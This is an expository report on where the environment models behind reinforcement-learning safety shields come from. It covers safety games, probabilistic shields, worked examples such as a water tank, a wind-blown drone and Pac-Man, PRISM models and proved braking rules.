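# Where the environment model behind a safety shield comes from

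## What a shield is and what it must know about its environment

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a program that blocks or replaces a learning agent's actions when they could lead to a violation of a safety rule. It identifies these actions using an abstract model, a simplified description of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. Someone has to make this model before computing the shield, and if the model is wrong, the shield can allow unsafe actions.

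Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. Over many repetitions, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions from observations, to collect as much reward as it can over time. The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent starts without these probabilities and learns what its actions do by taking them.

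### Why exploration can do lasting damage

Much of the theory of exploration, in which an agent learns by trying actions, assumes ergodicity. This means that from any state, some course of action leads to any other state, so the agent can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) compares this assumption with simplified assumptions about noise. An algorithm designed for textbook noise often does only slightly worse on real noise. But an algorithm designed for a world without fatal mistakes may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because its design doesn't account for them.

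Robots provide small-scale examples of the damage exploration can do. The machine in *The Open Ant* (2026) can tolerate random movement because it has large motors for its size and joints that cannot make it collide with itself, but it still gradually wore holes in its feet while learning. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists worse outcomes from exploration with a robot arm: broken fragile objects, items knocked out of reach, and damage to the arm itself. Adding a learned failure predictor and a recovery routine reduced the failures that needed human intervention by 73.1 per cent on average during training on the real arm, which still left more than a quarter of them.

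Punishing accidents through the reward has a similar limit, because the agent must have some accidents before it can learn from the penalty. Even afterwards, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent acting on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. A shield is meant to provide that guarantee during and after learning.

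### Acting before or after the agent's choice

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took the idea of a shield from earlier work on reactive systems (programs that continually respond to inputs) and adapted it to learning agents in two ways. A preemptive shield, which later papers call a pre-shield, gives the agent a list of the actions that are currently safe, and the agent picks from the list. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the action the agent has picked and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one.

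A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and several popular algorithms have such a version. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, but someone must decide what reward a rejected action gets during training. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. The agent can receive a penalty for the action it proposed, or it can receive the reward for the action the shield substituted. A penalized agent may still propose unsafe actions occasionally, and an agent that receives the substitute's reward has no reason to stop proposing them, so the post-shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

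Both designs must determine which actions are safe in each situation, and both do this using a safety specification and an abstract model.

### The rule and the model

A safety specification is a formal rule about what must never happen. By definition, a finite record of events is enough to prove any violation. Engineers usually write these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Standard algorithms then translate the rules into an automaton, a machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state when a rule is broken.

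Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank. The tank holds 100 litres. When the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter per second, and when it is closed none do. Between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out, depending on demand. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the fill level in a way nobody knows, which is what the agent has to learn. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear every valve setting must last at least three seconds. In temporal logic:

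```
G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

G means "at every moment" and X means "one second later". So the third line means that whenever the valve is open at one moment and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that.

To decide what to do, the shield needs the abstract model as well as the rule. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, and how long before depends on its speed and its brakes. The abstract model provides this information, which is missing from the rule "do not go over the cliff".

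Alshiekh and colleagues define the abstract model as an automaton that reads a label and an action as a pair at each step and has some states marked as acceptable. An observation map f assigns each state of the real environment a label, which records the facts that matter for safety. The automaton is an abstraction of the environment if, for every sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ … that the real environment can produce under actions a₀, a₁, a₂ …, it reads (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁), (f(s₂), a₂) … without ever leaving its acceptable states.

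So the automaton must accept everything that can really happen, though it may also accept things that can't. Such a model is called conservative, or an over-approximation, and the relation between the real system and the model is called conformance. The tank's model leaves out the heater and specifies only how the level can change each second. The level rises by between 0 and 2 litres with the valve open (inflow of 1 to 2, minus outflow of 0 to 1) and falls by between 0 and 1 litre with the valve closed.

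Leaving out the heater is harmless because it has no effect on the level. A modeller can even drop a *feature* of the environment that does affect safety, such as a gauge of current demand, and the model can remain conservative by allowing for every value the feature might take. But if the modeller leaves out a *behaviour*, something the water can do, the condition fails. Dropping irrelevant features also makes the computation possible. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, report that in their experiments the safety-relevant part of the environment was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

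The observation map has different names in different papers. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call it a translation function. In their software, the user writes it as a short piece of Python that turns each observation into values of the model's variables, rounding continuous readings where the model is coarser. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) calls it a state mapping and includes it in the definition of a "compatible" environment, the only kind for which the shield's guarantee holds. This function must be correct too, because the shield gets all its information about the environment through it.

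### The safety game

The safety rule and the environment model together define a safety game between two players, the agent and the environment. Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the model automaton. In each round, the environment chooses the next label, the agent responds with an action, and both automata update. The agent loses if the specification automaton ever reaches its error state. Solving the game gives, for each state, the actions after which the agent can still maintain safety. The environment can do anything the model accepts, however unlikely, so a winning strategy is safe against every behaviour in the model.

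Könighofer and colleagues describe an algorithm that solves the game by working backwards from the set of unsafe states. It adds every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads into the set. These added states are dangerous because the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding an unsafe one. The algorithm repeats this step with the enlarged set until a round adds nothing new. The time this takes grows linearly with the size of the game. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action if and only if it keeps the play inside that region whatever the environment does.

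For the tank, the product of rule and model has 602 states. One combines all states in which the rule has been broken. Another combines all states in which an observation contradicts the model, and it counts as a win for the agent. Six valve histories (open or closed for one, two, or at least three seconds) times a hundred whole-litre levels would account for the other 600. Most of the 602 states are winning for the agent.

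The upper limit, which requires the level to stay below 100, illustrates the backward steps. If the valve must stay open for one more second, a level of 98 is dangerous, because an inflow of 2 with no outflow brings it to 100. If the valve must stay open for two more seconds, 96 is dangerous, because the level can reach 98 with one second to go. A valve that has just opened must then stay open for three seconds, so the dangerous levels begin at 94. The finished shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. From 93, the level can reach at most 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, which is within the limit. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 4 litres for closing the valve. A closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, in which up to 3 litres can leave, and 4 − 3 = 1 is the last whole litre above empty.

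Alshiekh and colleagues computed this shield in less than a second. In their simulation, the agent reached the best policy with or without the shield, but significantly faster with it.

They also prove that the shield never blocks an action unnecessarily. For each blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, but in which taking that action leads to a violation with some probability no matter what the agent does next. The shield cannot rule out this environment, so making it more lenient would be unsafe without learning more about the real environment and adding that to the model.

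### What a wrong number does

Suppose the modeller put the tank's maximum inflow at 2 litres per second, but the pipe can deliver 2.5. The shield still permits opening at 93, because in its model the level then rises no higher than 99. In the real tank the level can reach 93 + 3 × 2.5 = 100.5 (this report's own arithmetic, like the other altered figures for the tank below), so the tank can overflow even though the shield is switched on and working as designed. The error could go unnoticed for a long time, because from 93 the tank overflows only if inflow exceeds outflow by an average of at least 2⅓ litres per second over the three seconds.

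Suppose the modeller does not trust the figure of 2 and allows for 3. Three seconds can then add 9 litres, so the shield forbids opening above 90. This is safe whether the true maximum is 2, 2.5 or 3. But if it is 2, the agent loses the option of opening at 91, 92 and 93 litres. If the cheapest way to heat the water uses those levels, the agent will never find it.

An error in the model either omits behaviour, which makes the shield unsafe, or adds behaviour, which makes the shield restrictive. One model can contain both kinds of error. If it set the maximum inflow to 2 and the maximum outflow to 3, the shield would be too strict about running dry and too lax about overflowing.

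Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the model, so if the model misses something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it. "Safe" in a theorem about shields means safe in every environment that conforms to the model, and the theorem does not show whether a particular tank conforms.

The observation map can cause the same failure even when the model is perfect. If the gauge reads 2 litres low, the shield receives a reading of 93 when the level is 95 and permits opening, and the water can reach 101. Könighofer and colleagues mention a version of this problem that worries people who build robots and cars: a shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised the object in front of it.

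Omitting real behaviour from the model is a more serious error than adding behaviour that never occurs, and it is harder to notice. Added behaviour makes the agent perform worse than it could, which is visible in the daily results, but an omission may go unnoticed until there is an accident. This is a good reason to model the environment cautiously, but too much caution can make a shield impossible. If the modeller allowed for an inflow of 33 litres per second, three seconds of inflow would overflow the tank even from a level of 1. Closing the valve would let the tank run dry and opening it could cause a flood, so the game would have no winning strategy. No shield can guarantee safety where no safe action exists, and Könighofer and colleagues note that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement.

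Modellers often settle somewhere in between. In the driving experiments of *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, the shield used a fairly conservative model that matched reality most of the time, which was good enough to enforce the rule in the simulator. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to match reality all of the time, so the experiments support the safety of this shield, but the theorem does not.

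### Shields that accept a small risk

The safety game is too strict for many systems. A drone in gusty wind may have no strategy that rules out every collision, and the game gives a rare gust the same weight as a common breeze. Jansen and colleagues therefore computed shields from an MDP, which gives unlikely events less weight.

An MDP without its probabilities is a transition graph, which lists the possible next states after each action. If an adversary chooses among those states, the graph becomes a two-player game. A shield with an absolute guarantee therefore depends only on the list being complete, while a probabilistic shield also needs the probabilities.

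In the formulation of Könighofer and colleagues, an action is safe if, after it, the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most a threshold ε. "Minimal" means that the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. Write m(s, h) for this least achievable probability of harm from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. It is 0 if s is not unsafe and no steps remain. Otherwise

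m(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of getting from s to s′ by action a. Pranger and Könighofer call the sum for one particular action its risk, counting the action itself as the first of the h steps. Their shield allows the actions whose risk stays within the threshold, and if there are none, it allows the least risky. In the example they give for their software, h is 15 and the threshold 0.05. Jansen and colleagues had used a relative test, which blocks an action when its risk is too many times greater than that of the safest action available.

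The horizon h has to be finite in most applications, because an event with a small fixed chance at every step is certain to happen eventually. With an infinite horizon, a probabilistic shield would be almost as strict as an absolute one.

Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone on a grid. In a cell next to a building, flying north takes the drone to the free cell ahead with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into the wall. Flying east always hits the building. In the game version, the cell is dangerous because the environment can always choose the gust. In the MDP version, with p = 0.95 and a horizon of one step, flying north has a risk of 0.05, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits it and one with a threshold of 0.03 blocks it. An error in p can make a shield too permissive or too strict. If the true value of p is 0.90, the first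 shield still computes a risk of 0.05 and permits a move that fails one time in ten. If the true value is 0.99, the second shield blocks a move whose actual risk, 0.01, is below its threshold.

In one of their demonstrations, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Under the strict view, with the threshold ε at 0, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building and ended with a lower reward. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, keeping slightly more distance than an unshielded drone, and learned faster than it did without a shield. It had some collisions during training, but fewer at lower thresholds.

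However good the model is, small permitted risks can add up because the shield tests each action separately. Könighofer and colleagues describe a chain of four decisions, each offering a harmless action A and an action B that leads to harm with probability 0.1, under the rule that the total probability of harm must not exceed 0.1. The shield permits B at every step because the agent could still choose A at every later step. An agent that takes B all four times comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

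Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can allow every policy that keeps the probability of harm within a set limit while blocking every policy that exceeds it. Suppose an agent is sent at random to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted probability of harm is 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, while a policy that chooses it in both rooms exceeds it. When the agent is in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one, so the shield must either block a policy that is within the limit or allow one that is not. Heck and colleagues also build shields that keep the total probability of harm below the limit, but these block some safe policies. Their guarantees, too, hold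 within the assumed model.

### Where a model can come from

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of the environment. They argue that this is unavoidable, because if the set of safe actions depends on the state of the environment, the shield needs information about that dependence. Nine years later, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) still describes knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics as something that shielding methods typically require but that is seldom available in practice.

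A domain expert can write the environment model by hand, as with the tank. Engineers can also derive it from physical equations, or a program can compute it from a simulator. Other methods learn the model from data. They can infer an automaton from traces, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions. They can also estimate the probabilities of an MDP with a confidence interval around each, or fit a continuous model of the motion and widen its predictions to cover the model's error.

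Two measures make these sources comparable. Assurance is what the resulting shield guarantees and under which assumptions. Labor is the expert time, data and computing needed to build the model. Expert time is easy to underrate because papers on shielding tend to report computing time. Pranger and Könighofer's software automatically computes the shield and connects it to standard learning programs. They say that building the model can still take considerable effort, and that many reinforcement learning practitioners lack the necessary skill in specialised modelling languages.

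The tank example does well on both measures. Its shield guarantees that the water never overflows or runs dry and that the valve follows its three-second rule, provided that inflow and outflow stay within the stated ranges and the gauge is accurate. Building the shield required no data, less than a second of computing, and one person who knew the valve and could write temporal logic.

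## Models written by hand by domain experts

The most direct way to get an environment model is to have a domain expert write it, as with the water tank. This requires no recorded data, and the shield is ready before the agent takes its first action. The safety guarantee depends on the expert having left nothing out, and the method provides no way to check this.

### The work step by step

TempestPy, a Python library that Pranger and Könighofer published in 2026, illustrates the present workflow. It is built on Tempest, which they believe is the only available tool for computing shields from probabilistic models. Tempest uses a model checker called Storm, a program that calculates whether a model can reach certain states and with what probability. Before TempestPy, users had to write their own code to read Tempest's table of results and connect it to a learning program. Now they supply a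 model, a safety rule with a risk threshold, and an observation map.

Suppose the agent flies a drone that must not hit a building. The expert first chooses the model's variables. The rule concerns only the drone's position, so the model includes position. The expert then identifies what can change the position from one step to the next, such as the agent's action and the wind. The battery level matters only if the drone flies differently when the battery is low. Könighofer and colleagues give temperature and the delivery address as examples of features that a drone's shield can ignore.

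Leaving variables out keeps a model small, because each added variable multiplies the number of states. On a six-by-six grid, a drone's position alone gives 36 states. Adding a battery with 20 levels raises this to 720, and adding a second drone's position raises it to 25,920. Tempest lists every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces, as Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge.

The expert then writes the possible transitions. TempestPy reads models in the PRISM language, in which a model consists mainly of commands. *A Probabilistic Choreography Language for PRISM* (2025) gives the general form of a command: an action label in square brackets, a condition that must hold (the guard), and one or more updates, each with a weight. A model of the drone could look like this:

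```
mdp

const double gust = 0.05;
formula crashed = x=4 & y>=2 & y<=4;

module drone
  x : [1..6] init 1;
  y : [1..6] init 1;

  [north] !crashed & y<6 -> 1-gust : (y'=y+1)
                          + gust   : (y'=y+1) & (x'=min(x+1,6));
  [south] !crashed & y>1 -> 1-gust : (y'=y-1)
                          + gust   : (y'=y-1) & (x'=min(x+1,6));
  [east]  !crashed & x<6 -> (x'=x+1);
  [west]  !crashed & x>1 -> (x'=x-1);
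  [wreck] crashed        -> true;
endmodule

label "unsafe" = crashed;
```

Here x' stands for the value of x after the step. The first command means that if the drone has not crashed and is not in the top row, flying north takes it one cell north with probability 0.95, and one cell north and one cell east with probability 0.05. The building fills three cells of column 4. The last command keeps a crashed drone where it is.

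The observation map, in TempestPy a short Python function, connects this grid to the real drone. If the drone reports its position in metres and each cell is five metres wide, the function could be:

```
def translate(obs):
    return {"x": int(obs["east"] // 5) + 1,
            "y": int(obs["north"] // 5) + 1}
```

Even these three lines involve a safety decision. The building begins 15 metres east, so a drone at 14.9 metres is in column 3, outside the building, but if its arms are half a metre long, it has already hit the wall. The expert can enlarge the building in the model, which reduces the usable space, or shrink the cells to one metre, which raises the number of states from 36 to 900 and still doesn't account for the arms.

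To compute the shield, the user passes the model and a query to TempestPy. The query `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` is for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. The user sets the threshold afterwards and can therefore try a stricter or looser shield without repeating the calculation. For a post-shield, the user also chooses what replaces a blocked action. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking or doing nothing, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent itself rates highest. Doing nothing is a poor choice for some systems, such as a drone that drifts.

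Pranger and Könighofer also provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid games for practice, with slippery floors and moving opponents. A single command generates the PRISM model from the game's definition, so the user does not have to write the model or the observation map. In one game, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava and slips with probability 0.1. Agents with shields set to thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The command works only for games built with the library. Anyone shielding a different environment still has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer call a "formidable challenge".

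### Worst case or probability

An expert writing the drone model has to supply the 0.05 probability of a gust, but may know that gusts occur without knowing how often. Telling a 5 per cent chance from a 3 per cent one would take hundreds of recorded moves. Könighofer and colleagues give a lack of data for the probabilities as one reason to assume the worst case instead.

In TempestPy, this means turning the MDP into a stochastic multiplayer game, in which other players choose some of the moves. The wind becomes a player:

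```
smg

player agent [north], [south], [east], [west] endplayer
player wind  [calm], [gust] endplayer
...
  [north] turn=0 & !crashed & y<6 -> (y'=y+1) & (turn'=1);
...
  [calm]  turn=1 -> (turn'=0);
  [gust]  turn=1 -> (x'=min(x+1,6)) & (turn'=0);
...
label "unsafe" = crashed & turn=0;
```

After each move by the drone, the wind either leaves it alone or pushes it one cell east, and the shield assumes that the wind picks whichever is worse. The expert now only has to know that such a push is possible. (The change has a side effect that is easy to miss. PRISM counts every transition as a step, so a horizon of 15 now covers only seven complete rounds of drone and wind.)

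Carr, Junges and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, 2022) proved that an absolute guarantee still needs only the transition graph when the agent observes just part of the environment's state. If the rule only lists states to avoid, any conservative model is enough, meaning one that includes every real transition, even if it also includes some that can't happen. If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, those extra transitions become a problem, because the shield might let the agent into a dead end that has an exit in the model but not in the real environment.

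A worst-case model makes the shield block more actions. The drone model has 108 combinations of a cell and a possible move. With no wind, a shield would block the 8 that fly straight into the building. With the wind as an opponent, it blocks 17. The 9 extra moves all end in the three cells just west of the building, where a gust could push the drone into the wall. If the expert knew that gusts had a probability of 0.05, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 would permit all 9. The number of extra blocked moves grows quickly in tight spaces. With a second building in column 2, column 3 becomes a street between the two, and the worst-case shield closes it completely.

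Carr and colleagues found the same drawback in their Evade experiment, where an agent with limited vision has to escape a faster robot. The shield blocked some actions that were very unlikely to cause a collision. Unshielded agents took those actions and rarely collided, so the shield hardly improved rewards. Where a violation is merely unfortunate, Carr and colleagues suggest fading out an overcautious shield once the agent has learned from it. On average across six tasks, an agent trained without a shield broke the rule in 3,153 of 5,000 episodes. An agent whose shield they gradually phased out did so in 27, and one that kept its shield never did.

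A worst-case assumption is useless for some uncertainties. Könighofer and colleagues mention sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but sometimes with catastrophic results. Assuming they never fail is too optimistic, but assuming they always fail leaves the agent nothing it can do, so the expert needs a probability of failure. A multiplayer game can include both kinds of uncertainty, for example by treating another aircraft as an opponent and a motor fault as a random event. It is reasonable to assume the worst about anything that has intentions or has never been measured, and to use probabilities for frequent, measured noise.

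### How the published models were made

Alshiekh and colleagues used exact models for their two grid worlds. In the 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In the 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid the walls and an opponent circling the centre. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute, respectively. Exact models were easy to write because both environments were games whose rules a modeller could copy.

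Their model for a simulated car was much coarser. The car drove around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The learning agent received the car's position and heading, but the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing the shield took 2 seconds, and the shielded car never crashed.

Alshiekh and colleagues give no derivation for the figure of 60, but a short calculation suggests that it is more than enough. A car driving straight at a wall needs twelve steps to turn parallel to it. In that time it gets between 21 and 24 pixels closer, depending on whether it turns or moves first in each step (the car's length would add to this). An expert who knows the car's speed and turning rate can set such a distance without modelling the road.

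In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. One of the shield's rules made the submarine surface in time, and another forbade surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers aboard. The agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator's internal state. With the shield, the agent committed no violations and scored about the same as without it. The experiment therefore supports the hand-written rules and model, but it doesn't show whether a shield could have worked from the images, which are all that a camera on a real submarine would provide.

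Two drone demonstrations by Könighofer and colleagues illustrate both treatments of uncertainty. In the first, a drone delivers packages while a second drone flies in the same area. The modellers assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so they did not have to study how it actually flew. The shielded agent never broke the safety rule and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. In the second demonstration, a drone flies between buildings in wind. The modellers gave each cell its own wind direction but used the same 5 per cent wind probability everywhere.

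Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, wrote part of their model by hand and estimated the rest. They modelled Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. By hand, they specified the order of turns, the states in which a ghost catches the player, and the maze as a network of connected positions. A script generated the PRISM code for mazes of different sizes. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour by watching them in smaller mazes. For each ghost position and each zone the player could be in, such as near or far, north or south, they counted how often the ghost went each way and divided by the total, so 70 left turns in 100 cases gave turning left a probability of 0.7.

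The zones were themselves an expert judgement, based on the assumption that a ghost responds to the player's approximate position rather than the exact one. This reduced the amount of observation needed and made the estimates reusable in new mazes.

For the standard maze, the part of the model that matters for safety still had about 10¹² states. Jansen and colleagues looked only 10 steps ahead, computed the shield in pieces of around a million states, and treated each ghost separately. The largest case took almost six hours on a single processor core. The results over 300 training games were:

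| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | 0% | 0% |

They attribute the poor results with three and four ghosts to the short horizon, since ten steps of foresight are too few to avoid being surrounded. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may also have contributed. Suppose the player is trapped in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. Each calculation gives a low risk, because the player can escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left, so the combined risk is low too.

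Expert knowledge also helped limit the computation. In a second case study, fork-lift trucks fetched packages in a warehouse. The worst crowding was near the exit, so Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings closest to it. The share of successful runs rose from 16 per cent without a shield to 31 per cent with two shielded crossings, 59 per cent with four and 71 per cent with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference.

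### How hand-written models fail

The first drone model above leaves out a behaviour, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake. It lets the wind push the drone east when the drone flies north or south, but not when the drone is already flying east. In a real west wind, a drone that flies east from the cell two columns west of the building can overshoot column 3 and hit the wall. The shield computes a risk of zero for this move, so it permits the move at every threshold. The version with the wind as a player happens to avoid the mistake because the wind acts after every move. The two versions seem to differ only in whether they include a probability, and an expert could easily write the first one without noticing the omission.

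Estimating part of a model can introduce the same error. In the Pac-Man model, the probabilities of ghost moves come from counts, so a move that a ghost never made during the observations gets a probability of zero, even if the hand-written maze allows it.

A wrong constant can be just as harmful. If the car moved 9 pixels per step instead of 3, it would need at least 64 pixels to turn parallel to a wall, and a warning at 60 would come too late. Assuming the worst case does not remove this problem, because the opponent in the model still has limits. The wind in the game can blow any number of times, but it moves the drone only one cell at a time. If real gusts can carry the drone two cells, the shield will permit moves that end in the building. The hostile second drone also has a top speed in the model.

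The third common failure is that an actor breaks the rules the expert assumed. In the 15 by 9 grid world, an exact model contains the opponent's circuit. If the opponent left that circuit, the shield would receive an observation that contradicts the model, which counts as a win for the agent, as in the water tank's game. The shield would then move permanently to a state in which every action is safe by definition, so a single contradiction would be enough to stop it from blocking anything.

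That is consistent with a guarantee that covers only environments matching the model, but it is a bad way to run a machine. An engineer could instead have the system treat the contradiction as an alarm and stop. Könighofer and colleagues recommend something similar. In any state from which the model offers no guaranteed way to stay safe, the system should use a fallback fixed in advance, such as braking or landing.

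MiniGridSafe models other actors cautiously. In one of its games, an opponent patrols a fixed route, but the exported model lets it leave the route and move against the agent, so the shield does not depend on the route. The shielded agent still learned to reach its goal quickly, while the unshielded agent did not learn to avoid the opponent. In a narrower space, the same caution could have left the shielded agent with no safe move.

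### How much work it takes

Neither Alshiekh and colleagues nor Pranger and Könighofer report how many hours their models took to write, how long the models were, or how often they had to correct them. Alshiekh and colleagues do call the effort of building an abstraction "well-spent".

The drone example suggests that typing the model is a small part of the work, since the whole model is only about 20 lines long. The time goes into finding out what the wind can do, how far the drone's arms reach and whether the battery matters, and then into checking that each answer is in the right command. Some of this work can be reused for new cases. Jansen and colleagues used a script to generate models for many mazes, and their ghost estimates applied to all of them.

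### Drafts written by language models

Language models can do some of the writing. *UPPAAi* (2026) presents an extension of UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata (automata with clocks). The user describes a system in ordinary language, and a language model drafts the automata, the clocks and the properties to check. UPPAAL then checks the draft exhaustively. If it finds a sequence of events that breaks a requirement, the language model explains the sequence to the user, and they revise the automata together. The user keeps control of the requirements and can ask why a particular clock is there.

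How often such drafts are wrong depends on the specification language and the language model. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested how well language models translate plain descriptions into TLA+, a notation for describing how computer systems behave. On the stricter of its two automatic checks, in which a program explores the behaviour of the finished specification, DeepSeek r1:8b did best, with a reported 14 passes out of 26, and the Qwen3 models had 10 to 12 each. DeepSeek r1:8b is a small model, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Many drafts failed the earlier grammar check. Some contained formatting marks left over from chat answers or symbols from other programming languages, and some models wrote three to nine times as much text as the task required.

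A parser finds errors like these immediately. A forgotten behaviour is much harder to find, because a model checker compares the model with the requirements and has no access to the real environment. Omissions can even make a draft more likely to pass a safety check, because a missing behaviour cannot produce a violation. The drone model without eastward gusts is valid PRISM, and Storm would correctly calculate the risks in that model. Only a person who knows how drones fly in the wind, or a comparison with real flights, would reveal the gap.

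Language models may be more useful for finding such gaps than for writing the first draft. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes an experiment in which Wu and Lee had GPT-4 write formal properties for UPPAAL models. GPT-4 could do this given either the model without the full requirements or the requirements without the model. Wu and Lee recommend that developers first list properties themselves and then use the language model to look for any they missed. The same order would suit environment models, with an expert writing the transitions and then asking the language model what else the wind, the drone or the other aircraft could do. For a worst-case model with a rule that only lists states to avoid, a mistaken suggestion would at most block some safe actions, provided the expert only adds behaviours on the language model's advice.

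## Models derived from physical equations

For vehicles and robots, an engineer can often write a few equations of motion and derive the possible transitions from them. This rules out mistakes like the missing eastward gust in the drone model. If the drone's velocity equals the commanded velocity plus the wind's velocity, the wind affects the drone whichever way it flies.

Nobody knows the exact strength of a car's brakes or of the next gust, so the engineer gives a range for each parameter, such as the braking deceleration, and a range for each disturbance, which may change from moment to moment. The model is conservative if the real motion always fits the equations for some values within these ranges. Because position and speed vary continuously, the model has infinitely many states, and the algorithm that solved the water tank's game does not work on it directly. The engineer can instead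 prove that a certain condition on actions keeps the system safe for all time, or compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get to within a given time, and err on the side of making it too large.

### A proved braking rule

Suppose a car drives straight towards a wall at speed v. At least every e seconds, the agent chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate b. In the worst case, a car that accelerates does so for the full e seconds. It then covers ev + Ae²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Ae, from which it needs another (v + Ae)²/(2b) to stop. Accelerating is therefore safe only if the distance left is at least the sum of the two, which simplifies to

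[v² + (A + b)(Ae² + 2ev)] / (2b).

For v = 10 m/s, b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, the formula gives about 11.4 m, with 1.0 m travelled before the brakes come on and 10.4 m while braking. (These numbers and the variations below are illustrative arithmetic, not experimental results.) The formula assumes a straight, flat road, a stationary wall, brakes that immediately deliver at least b, an engine that delivers at most A, and exact readings of speed and distance.

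*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* gives the same rule for a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. It uses differential dynamic logic, a notation for hybrid systems, in which a program makes decisions at intervals and a physical process runs continuously in between. With the car at position x and the wall at position m, the model looks like this:

```
Init:   A > 0, b > 0, e > 0, and x + v²/(2b) ≤ m
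Ctrl:   either  a := −b
        or      test  x + ev + Ae²/2 + (v + Ae)²/(2b) ≤ m,
                then  a := A
Plant:  x' = v,  v' = a,   for at most e seconds, while v ≥ 0
Safe:   x ≤ m

To prove:   Init → [(Ctrl ; Plant)*] Safe
```

Here x' and v' are rates of change. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The last line means that if the car starts in a state from which it can still stop in time, it never passes the wall, however many decisions the agent makes and whichever permitted actions it chooses.

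The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true through every repetition. Here the invariant is x + v²/(2b) ≤ m, which means the car could stop in time if it braked now. It implies Safe, because v²/(2b) is never negative. While the car brakes, x + v²/(2b) stays constant, since the position grows exactly as fast as the braking distance shrinks. While the car accelerates, the sum grows, and after e seconds it equals the left-hand side of the test in Ctrl. The test allows acceleration only if that value is at most m, so the invariant holds in both cases.

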